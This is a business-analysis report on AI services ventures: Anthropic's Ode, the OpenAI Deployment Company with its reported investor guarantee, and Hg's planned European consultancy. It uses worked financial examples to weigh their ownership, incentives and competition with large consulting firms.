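Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said on 22 October that Ode could not keep up with client demand, which he said was growing almost parabolically. 凤凰网's *黑石总裁否认AI泡沫论* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that he was speaking to Bloomberg Television after Blackstone published its quarterly results. He was responding to the investor Ken Griffin, who had said a few days earlier that AI was almost certainly in a bubble. Gray replied that in a bubble companies build capacity and then wait for customers, as telecoms companies did in the 1990s, while AI companies build and hope to keep up with the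 customers they already have.

Gray was speaking for Blackstone, which owns a share of Ode and has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. On its July earnings call, Blackstone (2026) valued its data-centre business at $185 billion, including sites under construction, and said that nine of its ten largest gains in the second quarter came from AI-related holdings. A general loss of confidence in AI would hurt all of these investments.

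The remark may still be accurate, because even modest demand could exceed Ode's capacity. If its 100 engineers work in teams of four, they can run 25 projects at once. If its investors own 300 companies and one in ten wants a project, Ode has 30 requests before it looks for outside clients. A waiting list would be good for Ode, but it would be weak evidence about the wider market that Gray was defending. Clients returning for a second project, or independent companies paying full price, would be stronger evidence, but the accounts of the interview mention neither.

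东方财富网's *黑石总裁JonGray：对AI基础设施赛道信心十足 算力需求远超供给* (2026) reports that Gray said on 3 November that spending on AI models across Blackstone's companies had risen 20-fold in a year. Actual spending is a stronger sign of demand, but Gray gave no starting amount, so the sums could still be small. A rise from $5,000 to $100,000 would also be 20-fold. Gray also said that AI was already bringing these companies financial gains in writing code, creating content and dealing with customers.

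Ode does not seem to be short of money. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, 100 engineers cost $40 million a year, and $1.5 billion would pay them for 37.5 years. Ode lacks people with the right experience, which is a good reason to buy whole firms such as Casper. Hg's European company will face the same shortage if it wants engineers of similar quality.

### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI's venture is larger, and OpenAI controls it more closely, with a majority stake. Bruno (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI launch two enterprise AI services companies*, cites Bloomberg's report that the venture raised more than $4 billion from 19 investors at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, was to lead the effort.

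A valuation "before the new money" is the price investors and founders agree on for what already exists. Adding $4 billion to $10 billion makes the company worth $14 billion, so investors who put in $4 billion would normally own about 29%. OpenAI would own about 71% if it held the rest. The new company had barely begun doing business, so most of the $10 billion must have been for what OpenAI would bring to it, such as its models, engineers and name.

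The investment firm TPG leads the outside investors in OpenAI's company, with Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield as its main partners. Technology Return's *Two deals* also lists SoftBank, Warburg Pincus, the Spanish bank BBVA and three consulting firms. The company can reach more than 2,000 businesses through these investors.

Bruno writes that no investor backed both ventures, but Technology Return lists Goldman Sachs in both. Technology Return is probably more complete on this point, because it covers events as late as July, while Bruno wrote on 7 May, within days of the first reports. Blackstone and Sequoia, which both back Ode, also invested in OpenAI itself, according to Bruno's list of investors in its $122 billion fundraising.

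Like Ode, the OpenAI Deployment Company gained much of its workforce by buying other companies. At its launch it acquired Tomoro, a consultancy that brought about 150 specialists, more people than Ode had in July. That month, OpenAI's company also agreed to buy Northslope, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*. Former employees of Palantir, a data-software company, founded Northslope, and both ventures have copied Palantir's practice of sending engineers to clients.

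Ode and the OpenAI Deployment Company may compete for many of the same clients. According to Technology Return, OpenAI's company targets large enterprises and multinationals, which would leave mid-sized businesses to Ode. But Bruno says both start with companies their investors own and then move on to other mid-sized businesses. Private-equity firms own companies of many sizes, so the first 2,000 prospects are unlikely to all be multinationals.

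OpenAI's engineers also install Frontier, the company's platform for businesses, which Technology Return describes as a "semantic layer" inside the client's systems. A semantic layer defines what the data in different programs means. A manufacturer's sales program might count a group of ten factories as one customer, while its billing program counts ten. An agent that reads both needs to know that the one customer and the ten are the same group. Once a client has built these definitions into Frontier and connected its agents to them, moving to another supplier would take considerable work.

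### The reported 17.5% guarantee

Technology Return also reports that OpenAI has guaranteed its outside investors a return of at least 17.5% a year for five years, with a limit on how much more they can make. It names no source, and Bruno's summary of the Bloomberg report does not mention a guarantee, so the figure is less certain than the amount raised.

The cost depends on whether the 17.5% annual return compounds, which Technology Return does not specify. If it does, an investment of $4 billion would grow to about $9.0 billion after five years ($4 billion × 1.175⁵). If the 17.5% applies only to the original $4 billion, the investors would gain $700 million a year and end with $7.5 billion.

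The investors hold preferred equity, shares that entitle them to payment before the ordinary shareholders. Suppose the return compounds, the company pays out nothing for five years, and outside investors own 29% of it. Their stake would be worth $9.0 billion, and the guarantee would cost OpenAI nothing, if the company were worth about $31 billion, more than twice its starting value.

If the company were still worth $14 billion, an ordinary 29% stake would bring the investors only their original $4 billion. With the guarantee, they would take $9 billion, leaving OpenAI with $5 billion instead of $10 billion. If the company's value had fallen to $6 billion, the investors would take all of it, and whether OpenAI would owe them another $3 billion depends on the guarantee's wording. If their protection comes only from their preferred shares, they would have no claim on OpenAI for the rest.

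OpenAI and its shareholders therefore bear most of the risk. The guaranteed gain of about $5 billion is large for a new services business but small next to the $122 billion that OpenAI had just raised. The investors still face the risk that OpenAI can't pay. SoftBank and TPG also own shares in OpenAI, so they would bear part of the cost of any payment under the guarantee.

OpenAI would be paying a high price for this money. Yields on dollar loans to software companies had reached about 12% in the spring, and the successful payroll-software investment in the earlier example returned about 18% a year to a fund that took the full risk of failure. OpenAI is offering investors nearly as much at much less risk. It had no shortage of cash, so it probably accepted these terms for access to the investors' 2,000 companies and the chance to win them before Anthropic did. The limit on investors' gains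 also leaves OpenAI with most of the profit if the venture becomes very valuable.

### How the two compare

According to Technology Return, Ode's investors have no such protection. They hold common equity, ordinary shares whose owners are paid only after all other claims are met. If Ode fails, Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman could each lose $300 million.

| | Ode | OpenAI Deployment Company |
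|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Anthropic and eight investment firms; shares not public | OpenAI holds a majority; 19 outside investors hold the rest |
| Control | Standalone company; Blackstone has a board seat | OpenAI |
| Investor protection | None reported; ordinary shares | Preferred shares and a reported minimum of 17.5% a year for five years |
| Source of clients | Hundreds of companies that its investors own, plus independent mid-sized businesses | More than 2,000 companies within its investors' reach, plus other businesses |

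These terms give the investors different reasons to help. Ode's owners make money on their shares only if Ode does well, so they should care about its prices, its costs and the clients it turns away. Investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company can expect their return even if it performs only moderately well, as long as OpenAI can pay. Their main reason to send it clients is that they also own those clients and want them to benefit.

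Because OpenAI controls the Deployment Company, it can accept low profits on the engineers' work in order to sell more of its models, and no outside owner can stop it. At Ode, the investment firms have put in most of the money, and they gain nothing directly when a client spends more on Claude unless they also own shares in Anthropic, as Blackstone does. They therefore have more reason to insist that Ode's own projects make a profit.

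The European company's backers have not disclosed their financial terms, so it's unclear which of these arrangements theirs will resemble. Hg also brings fewer potential clients. It owns around 60 companies, most of them software companies, and the new company will soon need to find customers elsewhere to grow as Ode's investors hope Ode will.

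## The European plan: the October report and the November announcement

When the *Financial Times* reported the plan on 23 October 2026, Anthropic and Hg declined to comment. Hg confirmed the main points eleven days later. Details such as the company's offices and its target clients come only from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

### What the newspaper's sources described

The sources described an independent company that would open by the end of 2026, with hubs in London and Berlin. According to Stanciuc, it would mainly target software companies that sell to other businesses, along with other white-collar industries. Its engineers would help clients design new AI products or support existing projects, and would also work for companies that Hg owns.

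The European plan targets software companies, whereas Ode's announced targets were community banks, manufacturers and health systems. A software company can sell the finished agent to its own customers, as LogicGate is doing, and its programmers can maintain the agent after the consultancy's engineers leave. But those programmers can also use Claude to build an agent themselves, so software companies are the clients most likely to decide they don't need a consultancy.

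Hg's website lists offices in London, Munich, New York, Paris, San Francisco and Singapore, but not Berlin, so the consultancy would need its own premises there. Two hubs are also few for a continent, since forward-deployed engineers work at the client's site and a client in Milan or Warsaw would have to pay for a lot of travel.

Other outlets picked up the story within a day. *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, repeats that Anthropic also works with other European buyout firms and that this would be the first independent European consultancy it had backed. These accounts all draw on the same *Financial Times* report, so their agreement doesn't make the details more certain.

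Some coverage made the venture sound more like Anthropic's own than the sources did. Ward-Brennan (2026), *Anthropic partners with British private equity firm to launch consultancy arm*, describes Anthropic as launching the business and calls it an arm, but it is a company with its own shareholders, not an arm of Anthropic. The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026) gives more attention to Hg and mentions the pressure on private-equity firms to make money from their software companies through AI after the sell-off. This pressure is a plausible motive for Hg, since HgT's shares still traded about 25% below net asset value in August.

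### What Hg confirmed on 3 November

In a one-sentence notice on its website, HgCapital Trust (2026) reports that Hg has agreed to invest in a new AI transformation company, "with participation from Anthropic and angel investors". Fundraising announcements usually name the lead investor first, and those "participating" have usually invested less. If Hg followed that custom, it is the main backer and Anthropic has a smaller stake, which is not the impression the October headlines gave.

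The angel investors were new. Angels are individuals who invest their own money in young companies, often backing founders they know. Their presence, and Hg's headline about a company that "raises funding", suggest that the business already had a founding team looking for money. The October accounts read more as if Anthropic and Hg had designed the business together. Both could be true if the two firms recruited the founders.

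Investegate, a financial news service, carries HgCapital Trust's longer announcement with an AI-generated summary. The right-hand column below is based on that summary.

| Detail | *Financial Times* report, 23 October | HgT announcement, 3 November (summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Independent company | Independent "ServiceCo" |
| Opening | By the end of 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| Anthropic's part | Investor, with money from its own balance sheet | Investor; source of money not mentioned |
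| Hg's part | Investor through its funds, including HgT | HgT and clients of the Saturn fund |
| Other investors | None named | Angel investors |
| Work | Engineers and consultants inside client businesses | Forward-deployed engineers who take clients from pilots to measurable results, using Claude |
| Clients | Business software firms, other white-collar industries, Hg's companies | European customers |
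| Offices | London and Berlin | Not mentioned |
| Sum invested | Not given | Not given |

Nothing in the right-hand column contradicts the newspaper's sources, who were right about the independent company, the investors and the timing. That makes their other details more believable. The two-sentence summary doesn't mention offices, but it is too short for that to mean Hg has dropped Berlin. "ServiceCo" is probably a placeholder, since dealmakers use the term as shorthand for a services company.

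According to the summary, the investment is supposed to give shareholders exposure to "AI productisation", though that phrase may be the software's and not HgT's own. If it is HgT's, it matters for the company's value, because productisation means turning custom work into something the company can sell repeatedly, at margins closer to a software company's. Ode's clients mostly own what they pay for, so a European company that wanted to reuse its work would have to ask for different terms.

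### Where the money comes from

Balance-sheet money is a company's own cash. If Anthropic invests €10 million this way and the consultancy fails, Anthropic and its shareholders lose €10 million.

Hg will invest mostly its clients' money, but it pays for its in-house AI work itself, as Papst reports. So if the European company takes over projects that Hg's specialists would otherwise do, some of the cost will move from Hg to its investors and to the companies that pay the fees.

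HgT usually tells its shareholders how much it is investing in a deal, even when the price is undisclosed. HgCapital Trust's *Hg announces an investment in OneStream* (2026) did not disclose the terms of the purchase but put HgT's share at about £93 million. Two months later, HgCapital Trust's *HG Capital Announces New Co-Investments in OneStream & Septeo* (2026) raised the total to about £100 million. HgCapital Trust's *HG Announces an Investment in Rightsline* gave a figure for a smaller deal, about £11 million. The size of HgT's investment in the European company is unspecified, according to the Investegate summary.

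The stake may be even smaller than the one in Rightsline, or the investors may not have agreed the amounts yet, since Hg announced only an agreement to invest. HgT's quarterly results of 5 November don't show which is true, because they cover the three months to 30 September, before the agreement. The holding could first appear in the figures for the end of December.

HgT has about 453 million shares, so if it invested £11 million in the consultancy and lost it all, the loss would be 2.4 pence a share, out of a net asset value of 529.5 pence. The stake would have to grow to about £29 million to add 4.0 pence a share, as the sale of Gen II did.

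Saturn could afford far more than that. In the OneStream deal alone, Hg passed $1.5 billion of the shares to other investors, as much as Ode's backers have reportedly committed in total. Hg may have chosen Saturn for another reason, such as which fund had money left to invest, so the choice of fund is weak evidence of the company's size.

Hg is known for buying software companies, so a consultancy is a new kind of business for it. In a press release on 21 September, Hg (2026) described itself as an investor in "software and services businesses". By 3 November, it had changed this to "technology and services businesses". The new description fits an AI consultancy better, though firms change these descriptions for many reasons.

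### The company in early December

As of early December 2026, the company still has no public name. On 21 November, the latest item about it on Hg's news page (Hg, 2026) was the 3 November release. It is not clear who will run the company, how many engineers it has hired, what it will charge or how its backers have divided the shares. It also has no public opening date, and fewer than four weeks of the year remain.

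Ode was named a little over ten weeks after it was announced. On the same timetable, the European company would be named in mid-January. Ode also had no engineering team until it bought Fractional AI, 17 days after the announcement, and the European company could also staff its offices by buying a firm. Launching with a dozen engineers in London would meet the backers' deadline, but a team that size would serve only a few clients at a time.

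Two further terms would affect the quality of the work: whether Anthropic lends the company engineers, as it does for Ode, and whether the company's own engineers may use competitors' models. According to the Investegate summary, the European company will build on Claude, but that could mean that it will prefer Claude or that it must use it.

### One project from each backer's side

The backers can do well even if the consultancy barely breaks even. The following example uses invented figures, except for Claude's prices and Anthropic's margin, and treats a dollar as equal to a euro.

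A payroll-software company wholly owned by one of Hg's funds has revenue of €30 million and 40 support staff, who each cost €60,000 a year. The consultancy charges a fixed €900,000 to build an agent that answers routine customer questions, such as why an employee's tax code changed. The engineers' time and other costs come to €850,000, so the consultancy makes a €50,000 profit.

The agent handles 200,000 questions a year. For each one it looks up the customer's records, checks the rules and drafts a reply, reading about 140,000 tokens and writing 20,000 over many steps. At Claude Opus 5's list price that costs 70 cents for reading and 50 cents for writing, so the yearly Claude bill is €240,000. The company also pays €120,000 a year for upkeep, which the consultancy provides at cost.

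With the agent in place, the company needs 16 fewer support staff and saves €960,000 a year. After paying for Claude and upkeep, its EBITDA rises by €600,000. This raises its margin by two percentage points, the increase Hg has asked of each of its companies. If the fund sells the company at 15 times EBITDA, the extra EBITDA adds €9 million to the price, or €8.1 million after the consultancy's fee.

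At the 44% gross margin Rolfes estimated, Anthropic keeps about €106,000 of the Claude bill each year. The table compares this result with some less tidy ones.

| What happens | Consultancy's profit | Anthropic's yearly gross profit from Claude | Change in the client's sale price, less the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project goes to plan | €50,000 | €106,000 | +€8.1 million |
| The work costs 20% more than expected | −€120,000 | €106,000 | +€8.1 million |
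| The client moves 80% of the tokens to small models | €50,000 | €21,000 | +€10.8 million |
| Competitors build similar agents and the client has to pass on the savings in lower prices | €50,000 | €106,000 | −€0.9 million |
| The client gives up after the pilot | €50,000 | Almost nothing | −€0.9 million |

Suppose Hg's investors own 50% of the consultancy, Anthropic owns 30%, and the angel investors and employees own the other 20%. If the work costs 20% more than expected, Anthropic loses €36,000, which its profit from Claude covers in about four months. Hg's investors lose €60,000, which is tiny compared with the rise in the client's value. The angel investors and employees lose €24,000 and get nothing from Claude or from the sale of the client, so they have the strongest reason to insist on proper prices, but their stake is the smallest.

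Anthropic and Hg have opposite interests when the client moves to small models. The Claude bill falls to €48,000 and the small models cost €12,000, so the client saves another €180,000 a year. Each euro cut from the client's total annual AI bill adds €15 to the client's sale price. For Anthropic, each euro less spent on Claude a year reduces annual gross profit by 44 cents. Hg's companies already favour small models, so Anthropic should expect this outcome once the client's own staff are running the system.

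When competitors force prices down, the client has paid €900,000 and has no extra profit to show a buyer. Building the agent might still have been right, because without it the client would have had to match those lower prices with its old costs. Anthropic earns the same whether or not the client keeps the savings, because the agent goes on answering questions either way.

Suppose the backers invest €50 million in total and lose all of it. Hg's investors would lose €25 million, and four projects like the first one, at companies Hg owns, would more than make up for it. Anthropic would lose €15 million and need about 36 such clients, each using Claude for four years, to recover it. But Anthropic gains from clients whoever owns them, while Hg's investors get the large gain only when Hg owns the client. If a project for an independent insurer goes to plan, their half of the profit is €25,000.

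The example makes the consultancy look good partly because its €600,000 gain is well above what Hg's companies usually expect from an AI project. HgCapital Trust reported $260 million for more than 1,600 projects, or roughly $160,000 each. At that level, a €900,000 fee would take about five and a half years to earn back from savings, about as long as Hg typically keeps a company. The savings would still add about $2.4 million to the price if the company were sold at 15 times EBITDA. Most of those 1,600 projects are probably much smaller than the one in the example.

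The example also assumes that the client would never have built the agent otherwise. If Hg's own specialists could have built the same agent a year later at Hg's expense, EBITDA would have risen before the sale anyway. The client would then have done better to wait, because it would have paid the consultancy €900,000 for only one extra year of savings, worth €600,000.

### Hg as investor and client

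Hg negotiates with technology suppliers on behalf of the companies it owns, and the services listed for them on its website include AI systems and tools "on best-in-market terms". Once the European company opens, Hg's funds will own part of one of those suppliers. This could create a conflict if, for example, the head of a payroll business that Hg owns has quotes from the European company and from a local firm that charges a third less. She knows that Hg appoints people to her board and has invested in the European company, which could influence her choice even if Hg never tells her which one to pick.

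The backers of such ventures say openly that they expect to benefit as owners of client companies. In GIC's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone Hellman Friedman and Goldman Sachs* (2026), Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs said that one reason for investing in Ode was to help Goldman's own portfolio companies. As with Ode, an owner with stakes in both the consultancy and its client usually loses more from a bad project than it gains from the fee.

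At Hg, though, different funds may hold the stakes in the consultancy and in the Hg companies it serves. Hg's smaller companies mostly belong to the Mercury and Genesis funds, while the consultancy's institutional money comes through Saturn. If the consultancy undercharges a Mercury company, Saturn's investors lose money and Mercury's gain, and the reverse happens if it overcharges. Some institutions have probably invested in both funds, which would reduce the effect. HgT's shareholders are better protected because HgT takes part in all of Hg's investments and so owns part of both sides, though not in equal amounts.

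Private-equity firms have ordinary ways to deal with this. The portfolio company can ask for competing bids, directors appointed by Hg can recuse themselves from the decision, and a committee of the fund's investors can review the contract. Whether any of these applies here depends on terms the backers have kept private.

Software companies outside Hg's portfolio may have a stronger objection. They are the European company's main target, and many compete with businesses that Hg owns. A forward-deployed engineer sees a client's code, product plans and customer complaints. A payroll-software firm that competes with one of Hg's would want to be sure that none of this information reached Hg, which might also want to buy the firm one day and could use it when negotiating the price. Strict confidentiality rules and keeping Hg's staff out of individual projects would help, but some competitors will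 hire someone else.

The other European private-equity firms that work with Anthropic could be wary for the same reason. Their software companies would be natural clients, but sending them to the European company would mean paying a business that a competitor partly owns. Eight investment firms back Ode, so none stands out as its owner. Hg is the only investment firm the backers have named in Europe, and adding a second might help the European company's sales more than the extra money would.

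The consultancy could also hurt the software companies Hg already owns. The other white-collar clients might well include accounting practices and law firms, which buy the kind of programs those companies sell. A Claude agent built for an accounting practice could connect to the practice's existing software and make it more useful. But the agent could also do half of what the practice was paying for, and the practice might then cancel some of its software licences.

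The stake in the European company would do little to make up for that. In February, Citywire put accounting, payroll and legal compliance at 72% of HgT's portfolio. On a net asset value of £2.4 billion, that is about £1.7 billion. If agents reduced the value of those holdings by 1%, HgT would lose about £17 million. That is more than it would invest in the European company if it put in the same amount as it did in Rightsline.

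## Consulting firms as rivals and partners

The European company could also take work from firms that already install Claude for their clients. Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) advise businesses on technology, and most have alliances with Anthropic. These alliances are meant to give the firms models for their fastest-growing work and to help Anthropic reach the world's largest companies.

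### How much depends on technology advice

Technology advice is already a major source of revenue for all five firms, Stanciuc notes. The market research firm Source Global estimates that clients will spend $420 billion on technology consultants in 2026, 8% more than in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). That includes $140 billion for advice and $236 billion for implementation, which is closer to what forward-deployed engineers do.

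Ward-Brennan reported on 28 October that the Big Four's UK revenue had grown by roughly 2% in the last financial year. That figure is probably for EY alone, since the article links it to EY's results and KPMG had not yet published its own. Ward-Brennan also reported that general consulting had shrunk, while AI and technology advice and mandatory regulatory work had grown.

The figures in the table below come from Colliander (2026), *EY:s delägare håvar in rekordbelopp*, except for Deloitte's, which are a year older and come from The Irish Times' *Deloitte UK’s revenues fall for first time in 15 years* (2025).

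| Firm | Total revenue | Consulting revenue | Sales of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, UK | £3.86 billion, up 2.1% | Down 3% | Up 46%, including data projects |
| EY, worldwide | $57 billion, up 4.7% | Not given | Up 49% |
| PwC, UK and Middle East | £6.2 billion, down 3% | Down about 10% | Not given |
| Deloitte, UK (previous year) | Down | £1.68 billion, down 10% | Not given |

*EY partner pay jumps to £870k despite consulting slump* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) shows that EY's UK growth came from deal advice, which rose 6%, and from tax and audit, which each rose 3%. Consulting fell for the third year in a row, even though sales of AI and data projects rose by almost half. Either those projects are still too small to offset the decline in other consulting work, or EY counts some of them in other divisions. *EY global revenue hits $57bn* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) credits AI demand with driving EY's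 growth worldwide.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a strategy firm outside the Big Four, earned 25% of its 2025 revenue from AI work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). BCG (2026) reported total revenue of $14.4 billion for the year, up 7%, with more than 40% of it from AI and technology services combined.

BCG also says its AI services grew by 25% during the year. If both figures count the same services, AI revenue rose from about $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion and supplied around 80% of the firm's growth, while its other revenue grew by less than 2%. A competitor that took only BCG's AI projects would therefore take the work behind most of its growth.

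### Six dollars of services for each dollar of software

Investors arguing for AI services companies often claim that businesses spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. Lichtenberg (2026) repeats the ratio without a source in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry*. It probably comes from Julien Bek, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, because the article's next sentence cites his April argument that the next great company would sell outcomes instead of software, though Lichtenberg does not attribute the number to him. Sequoia has invested in Ode, so it benefits if people believe the market is enormous.

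The six dollars of services for each dollar of software must include much more than technology consulting. Hg's Matthew Brockman put the software market at $1 trillion, so Source Global's $420 billion for technology consulting is only 42 cents per dollar of software. Bek's own examples of services are legal services, financial analysis and insurance processing. An AI company might one day do some of that work, but the European company plans to sell engineering and advice, so the $420 billion figure is a better guide to its market.

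### Anthropic's alliances

Anthropic works with consultancies through the Claude Partner Network, whose members help clients adopt Claude. It names Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among the members. Anthropic supports members with training, funding and staff.

According to SiliconANGLE, Deloitte made a deal with Anthropic in October 2025 that covers more than 470,000 staff, and KPMG signed one in May 2026 for its 276,000. PwC promised the same month to train 30,000 people on Claude. According to The State of AI's *Enterprise Strategy*, Accenture is also training 30,000 people and has set up a business group for its work with Anthropic.

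Giving 470,000 people access to Claude does not mean they use it often or well. KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin studied 1.4 million exchanges between KPMG staff and AI tools. *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Rema Serafi, who leads KPMG's American tax practice, said only 5% of the exchanges led to meaningful outcomes. Serafi found this encouraging because it left so much room for improvement.

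Besides giving staff access to Claude, KPMG's agreement builds Claude into Digital Gateway, its platform for client work, beginning with tax. It also makes KPMG Anthropic's preferred consulting partner for private equity. Through a service called KPMG Blaze, KPMG will use Claude Code to modernise the IT systems of companies owned by private-equity firms, the kind of client that Ode and the European company also want.

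### A supplier that competes with its partners

Many suppliers that sell through other firms face this problem. A carmaker that opens its own showroom next to an independent dealer may sell more cars, but the dealer may start promoting another make. Anthropic could easily lose more business through consulting firms than it gains from the new consultancy.

Suppose the European company wins a €2 million project that KPMG would otherwise have done with Claude, and earns €200,000 in profit. If Anthropic owns 30% of the company, its share is €60,000. Anthropic gains no extra Claude revenue, because the client would have used Claude either way. KPMG then installs a competitor's model for another client, which would have spent €200,000 a year on Claude. At the 44% gross margin that Harrison Rolfes estimated, Anthropic loses €88,000 a year, which exceeds its €60,000 gain before the first year ends.

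This gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep the new companies away from its partners' clients. But the partners can't see every decision that affects them, such as whether Anthropic recommends Accenture, KPMG or a company it partly owns when a manufacturer asks for help with Claude. Software suppliers often handle this with a rule that lets a partner register a prospective client, whom the supplier's own salespeople then leave alone for some months. Anthropic's announcement of Ode doesn't mention such a rule.

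The partners also risk losing staff. Anthropic awards its Claude certificates to individuals, not their employers, and records who has trained in what. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, presents this as a way to make sure that partners have the right skills. But an engineer who trains at PwC can take the certificate to another firm, and the European company will need to hire engineers with that training.

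Some critics worry more about client information. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said consultancies that work with AI laboratories were "letting the fox into the hen house", because the laboratories might learn from the consultancies' work and then replace them. KPMG says that Claude will not be trained on its clients' data, which will stay in KPMG's own secure environment. That answers the complaint about training, but Anthropic could still notice which kinds of work bring in the most revenue, since any supplier can see what its customers buy.

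So far the conflict has not stopped firms from partnering with Anthropic. KPMG signed its alliance about two weeks after Anthropic announced the company that became Ode, so it knew about the new competitor. Carole Streicher, who leads KPMG's advisory work for private equity, said of the big technology suppliers, "You can't think of them as the competitor". But she declined to say how KPMG's private-equity work would fit with Anthropic's venture. KPMG may have decided that clients would ask for Claude anyway, in which case refusing the alliance would have hurt KPMG more than Anthropic.

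### Does the European company serve a different market?

Anthropic tells its partners that they serve the largest enterprises and Ode serves mid-sized ones. Corfield told Lichtenberg that partners were not "overly concerned" and that demand was strong enough for everyone, though he called some displacement "likely inevitable".

This description reasonably fits the community banks and regional health systems that Anthropic had in mind for Ode, but it fits the European plan less well. The *Financial Times*' sources described the targets by industry rather than size, as business software companies and other white-collar firms. A white-collar client could be a law firm with 40 staff or an insurer with 40,000, and the insurer probably already employs a large consultancy.

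On average, Hg's own companies have roughly 2,300 employees and are worth about $3 billion including debt, so they can afford Accenture or KPMG. Anthropic also chose KPMG as its preferred partner for private-equity companies, so the European company and KPMG will probably compete for these clients.

Many of the projects may still be new business. Hg's specialists already do much of the AI work at its companies, so the European company might take over some of that work or do work nobody had time for. Smaller software companies may never have considered a Big Four firm. The first client list would help settle this, especially if it showed how many clients had also asked a large consultancy for a quote. If most had, Anthropic's description of a separate market would be wrong for Europe.

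### Why the large firms are not alarmed

Consultants told City AM that the plan was "unsurprising" because the industry had expected Anthropic to do something like this. Consulting firms have also begun to present themselves as technology companies, as Accenture, Capgemini and IBM did before them. The firms have had time to prepare for the new competitor, though it could still harm them.

Consulting firms have better reasons not to worry. If each of Ode's roughly 100 engineers brings in $1 million a year, its revenue will be $100 million, or about 0.04% of what clients spend on implementation worldwide. The European company will start even smaller. Accenture is giving Microsoft's Copilot assistant to about 743,000 employees, and it can assign hundreds of them to a single project in several countries.

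The large firms also know their clients' industries. Serafi argues that clients pay KPMG for its knowledge, not for technology. A multinational with subsidiaries in dozens of countries needs someone who understands the tax rules in each, and an engineer who knows Claude well can't supply that knowledge. Companies still hire consultants for unpopular decisions, too. Volkswagen turned to BCG and McKinsey while it considered cutting up to 100,000 jobs.

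Aiman Ezzat, Capgemini's chief executive, says technology consulting has been getting cheaper for decades. Capgemini would need three or four times as many people if it still worked as it did 20 years ago. When projects cost less, clients can afford more of them, and Source Global's 8% growth figure suggests that total spending is still rising.

### Why others think they should be

Chris Beauchamp, chief market analyst at the trading firm IG, told City AM that Anthropic was "parking its tanks on the European consultancy lawn" and would probably have more customers than it could handle. On the day the *Financial Times* published its report, Ward-Brennan called the plan a significant challenge to traditional consultancies and noted that Accenture's shares had fallen more than 4%.

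A small start-up can't account for a fall of that size in a company as large as Accenture. If the report did cause it, investors were probably reacting to what the plan suggested about the future. They were already nervous, with Accenture's shares down 27% for the year by late August and Capgemini's down 31%. The Financial Times' *Will the IT consulting share price rout ever end?* says investors fear the AI laboratories' deployment units more than the difficulty of changing the firms' business model. Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* raises the similar risk that technology companies now working with the Big Four could eventually weaken their position.

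Clients' opinions partly support the pessimists. In Source Global's latest survey, only one in three clients said that a technology project run by outside advisers had been wholly successful, and the Big Four scored worse than specialists such as Accenture. The share of clients planning to use the Big Four more in the next year fell to 55%, from 80% a year earlier. Source Global's Nicholas Jotischky said that clients increasingly wonder why they can't go straight to the technology firm. The European company would let them work almost directly with Anthropic.

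SharkNinja, an American maker of household appliances, worked directly with the data-software company Palantir for eight weeks to analyse its promotions and media spending. Its chief executive, Mark Barrocas, said this was much more effective than hiring a consultant who might not know the business.

Consultancies could lose far more business to clients that use AI to do the work themselves than to Ode or the European company. The German bank Commerzbank used to pay outside firms to trace how its old computer systems depended on one another, which could take months. AI now prepares the analysis in days. Bayer has 30 AI agents helping with code and tests as it replaces a large business system, and wants significantly fewer consultants on the project. The system's maker, SAP, says planned changes will cut the cost of outside consultants by up to 50%. Ezzat called that "ambitious" but agreed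 that costs were falling.

If AI reduced implementation spending by 10%, consultancies would lose $23.6 billion a year, more than 200 times the revenue assumed for Ode above. Horses for Sources' *How Anthropic is devouring IT services* notes that Anthropic had roughly the same revenue in April 2026 as TCS, an Indian technology-services firm that sold the kind of labour Anthropic's technology replaces. TCS was also preparing a formal partnership with Anthropic.

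The same change could hurt the European company. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, finds it "weird" that AI companies are building consultancies, because models good enough to replace office workers should also be able to help install themselves. Commerzbank's experience suggests the models already do some of this. For now, somebody still has to get permission to use the client's data, persuade staff to change how they work and take responsibility when the system fails.

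### Can a part-owned consultancy give neutral advice?

Anthropic profits when clients use Claude, so a consultancy it partly owns has a reason to recommend Claude even when another model would do the job as well for less. Ode's backers say in their joint release that it will help companies "rapidly bring Claude into their core business operations" (GIC, 2026), wording that takes the choice of model for granted before any engineer has met the client.

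In the earlier payroll-software example, Anthropic lost €85,000 a year in gross profit when the client moved most of its tokens to small models. Its 30% share of the consultancy's profit on that project was a one-time €15,000. Anthropic would therefore gain much more from a client staying with Claude than from its share of the consultancy's profit.

Independent clients have more reason to worry about biased advice than the companies Hg owns. Hg wants to sell its companies at a higher price, so it would want them to use the cheaper models, which would limit the bias in the advice they get. When an independent client saves money, none of the consultancy's owners gains unless the saving helps the consultancy win more work.

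The bias can arise even when the model is good. An engineer might build an agent where a simple rule in the existing software would be enough, or send every question to Claude when only one in five needs it. The system would work, so the client would have no obvious reason to complain.

Supporters of the model-maker's consultancy can reply that its engineers know the product better. Ode's engineers are in close contact with Anthropic, so they should notice sooner when a new version of Claude makes an old design unnecessary. This is more useful to a client that has already chosen Claude than to one still choosing a model, since knowing Claude well does not show whether Google's Gemini would be better.

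Knowing who owns "Ode with Anthropic" may not help a mid-sized client much. The client can expect the consultancy to recommend Claude, just as a buyer in a BMW showroom expects to be shown BMWs, but the car buyer can also test a Volvo. A mid-sized company hires AI engineers because it lacks people who can make that kind of comparison. Disclosing the shareholders also doesn't reveal any payments or discounts that depend on how much Claude the clients use.

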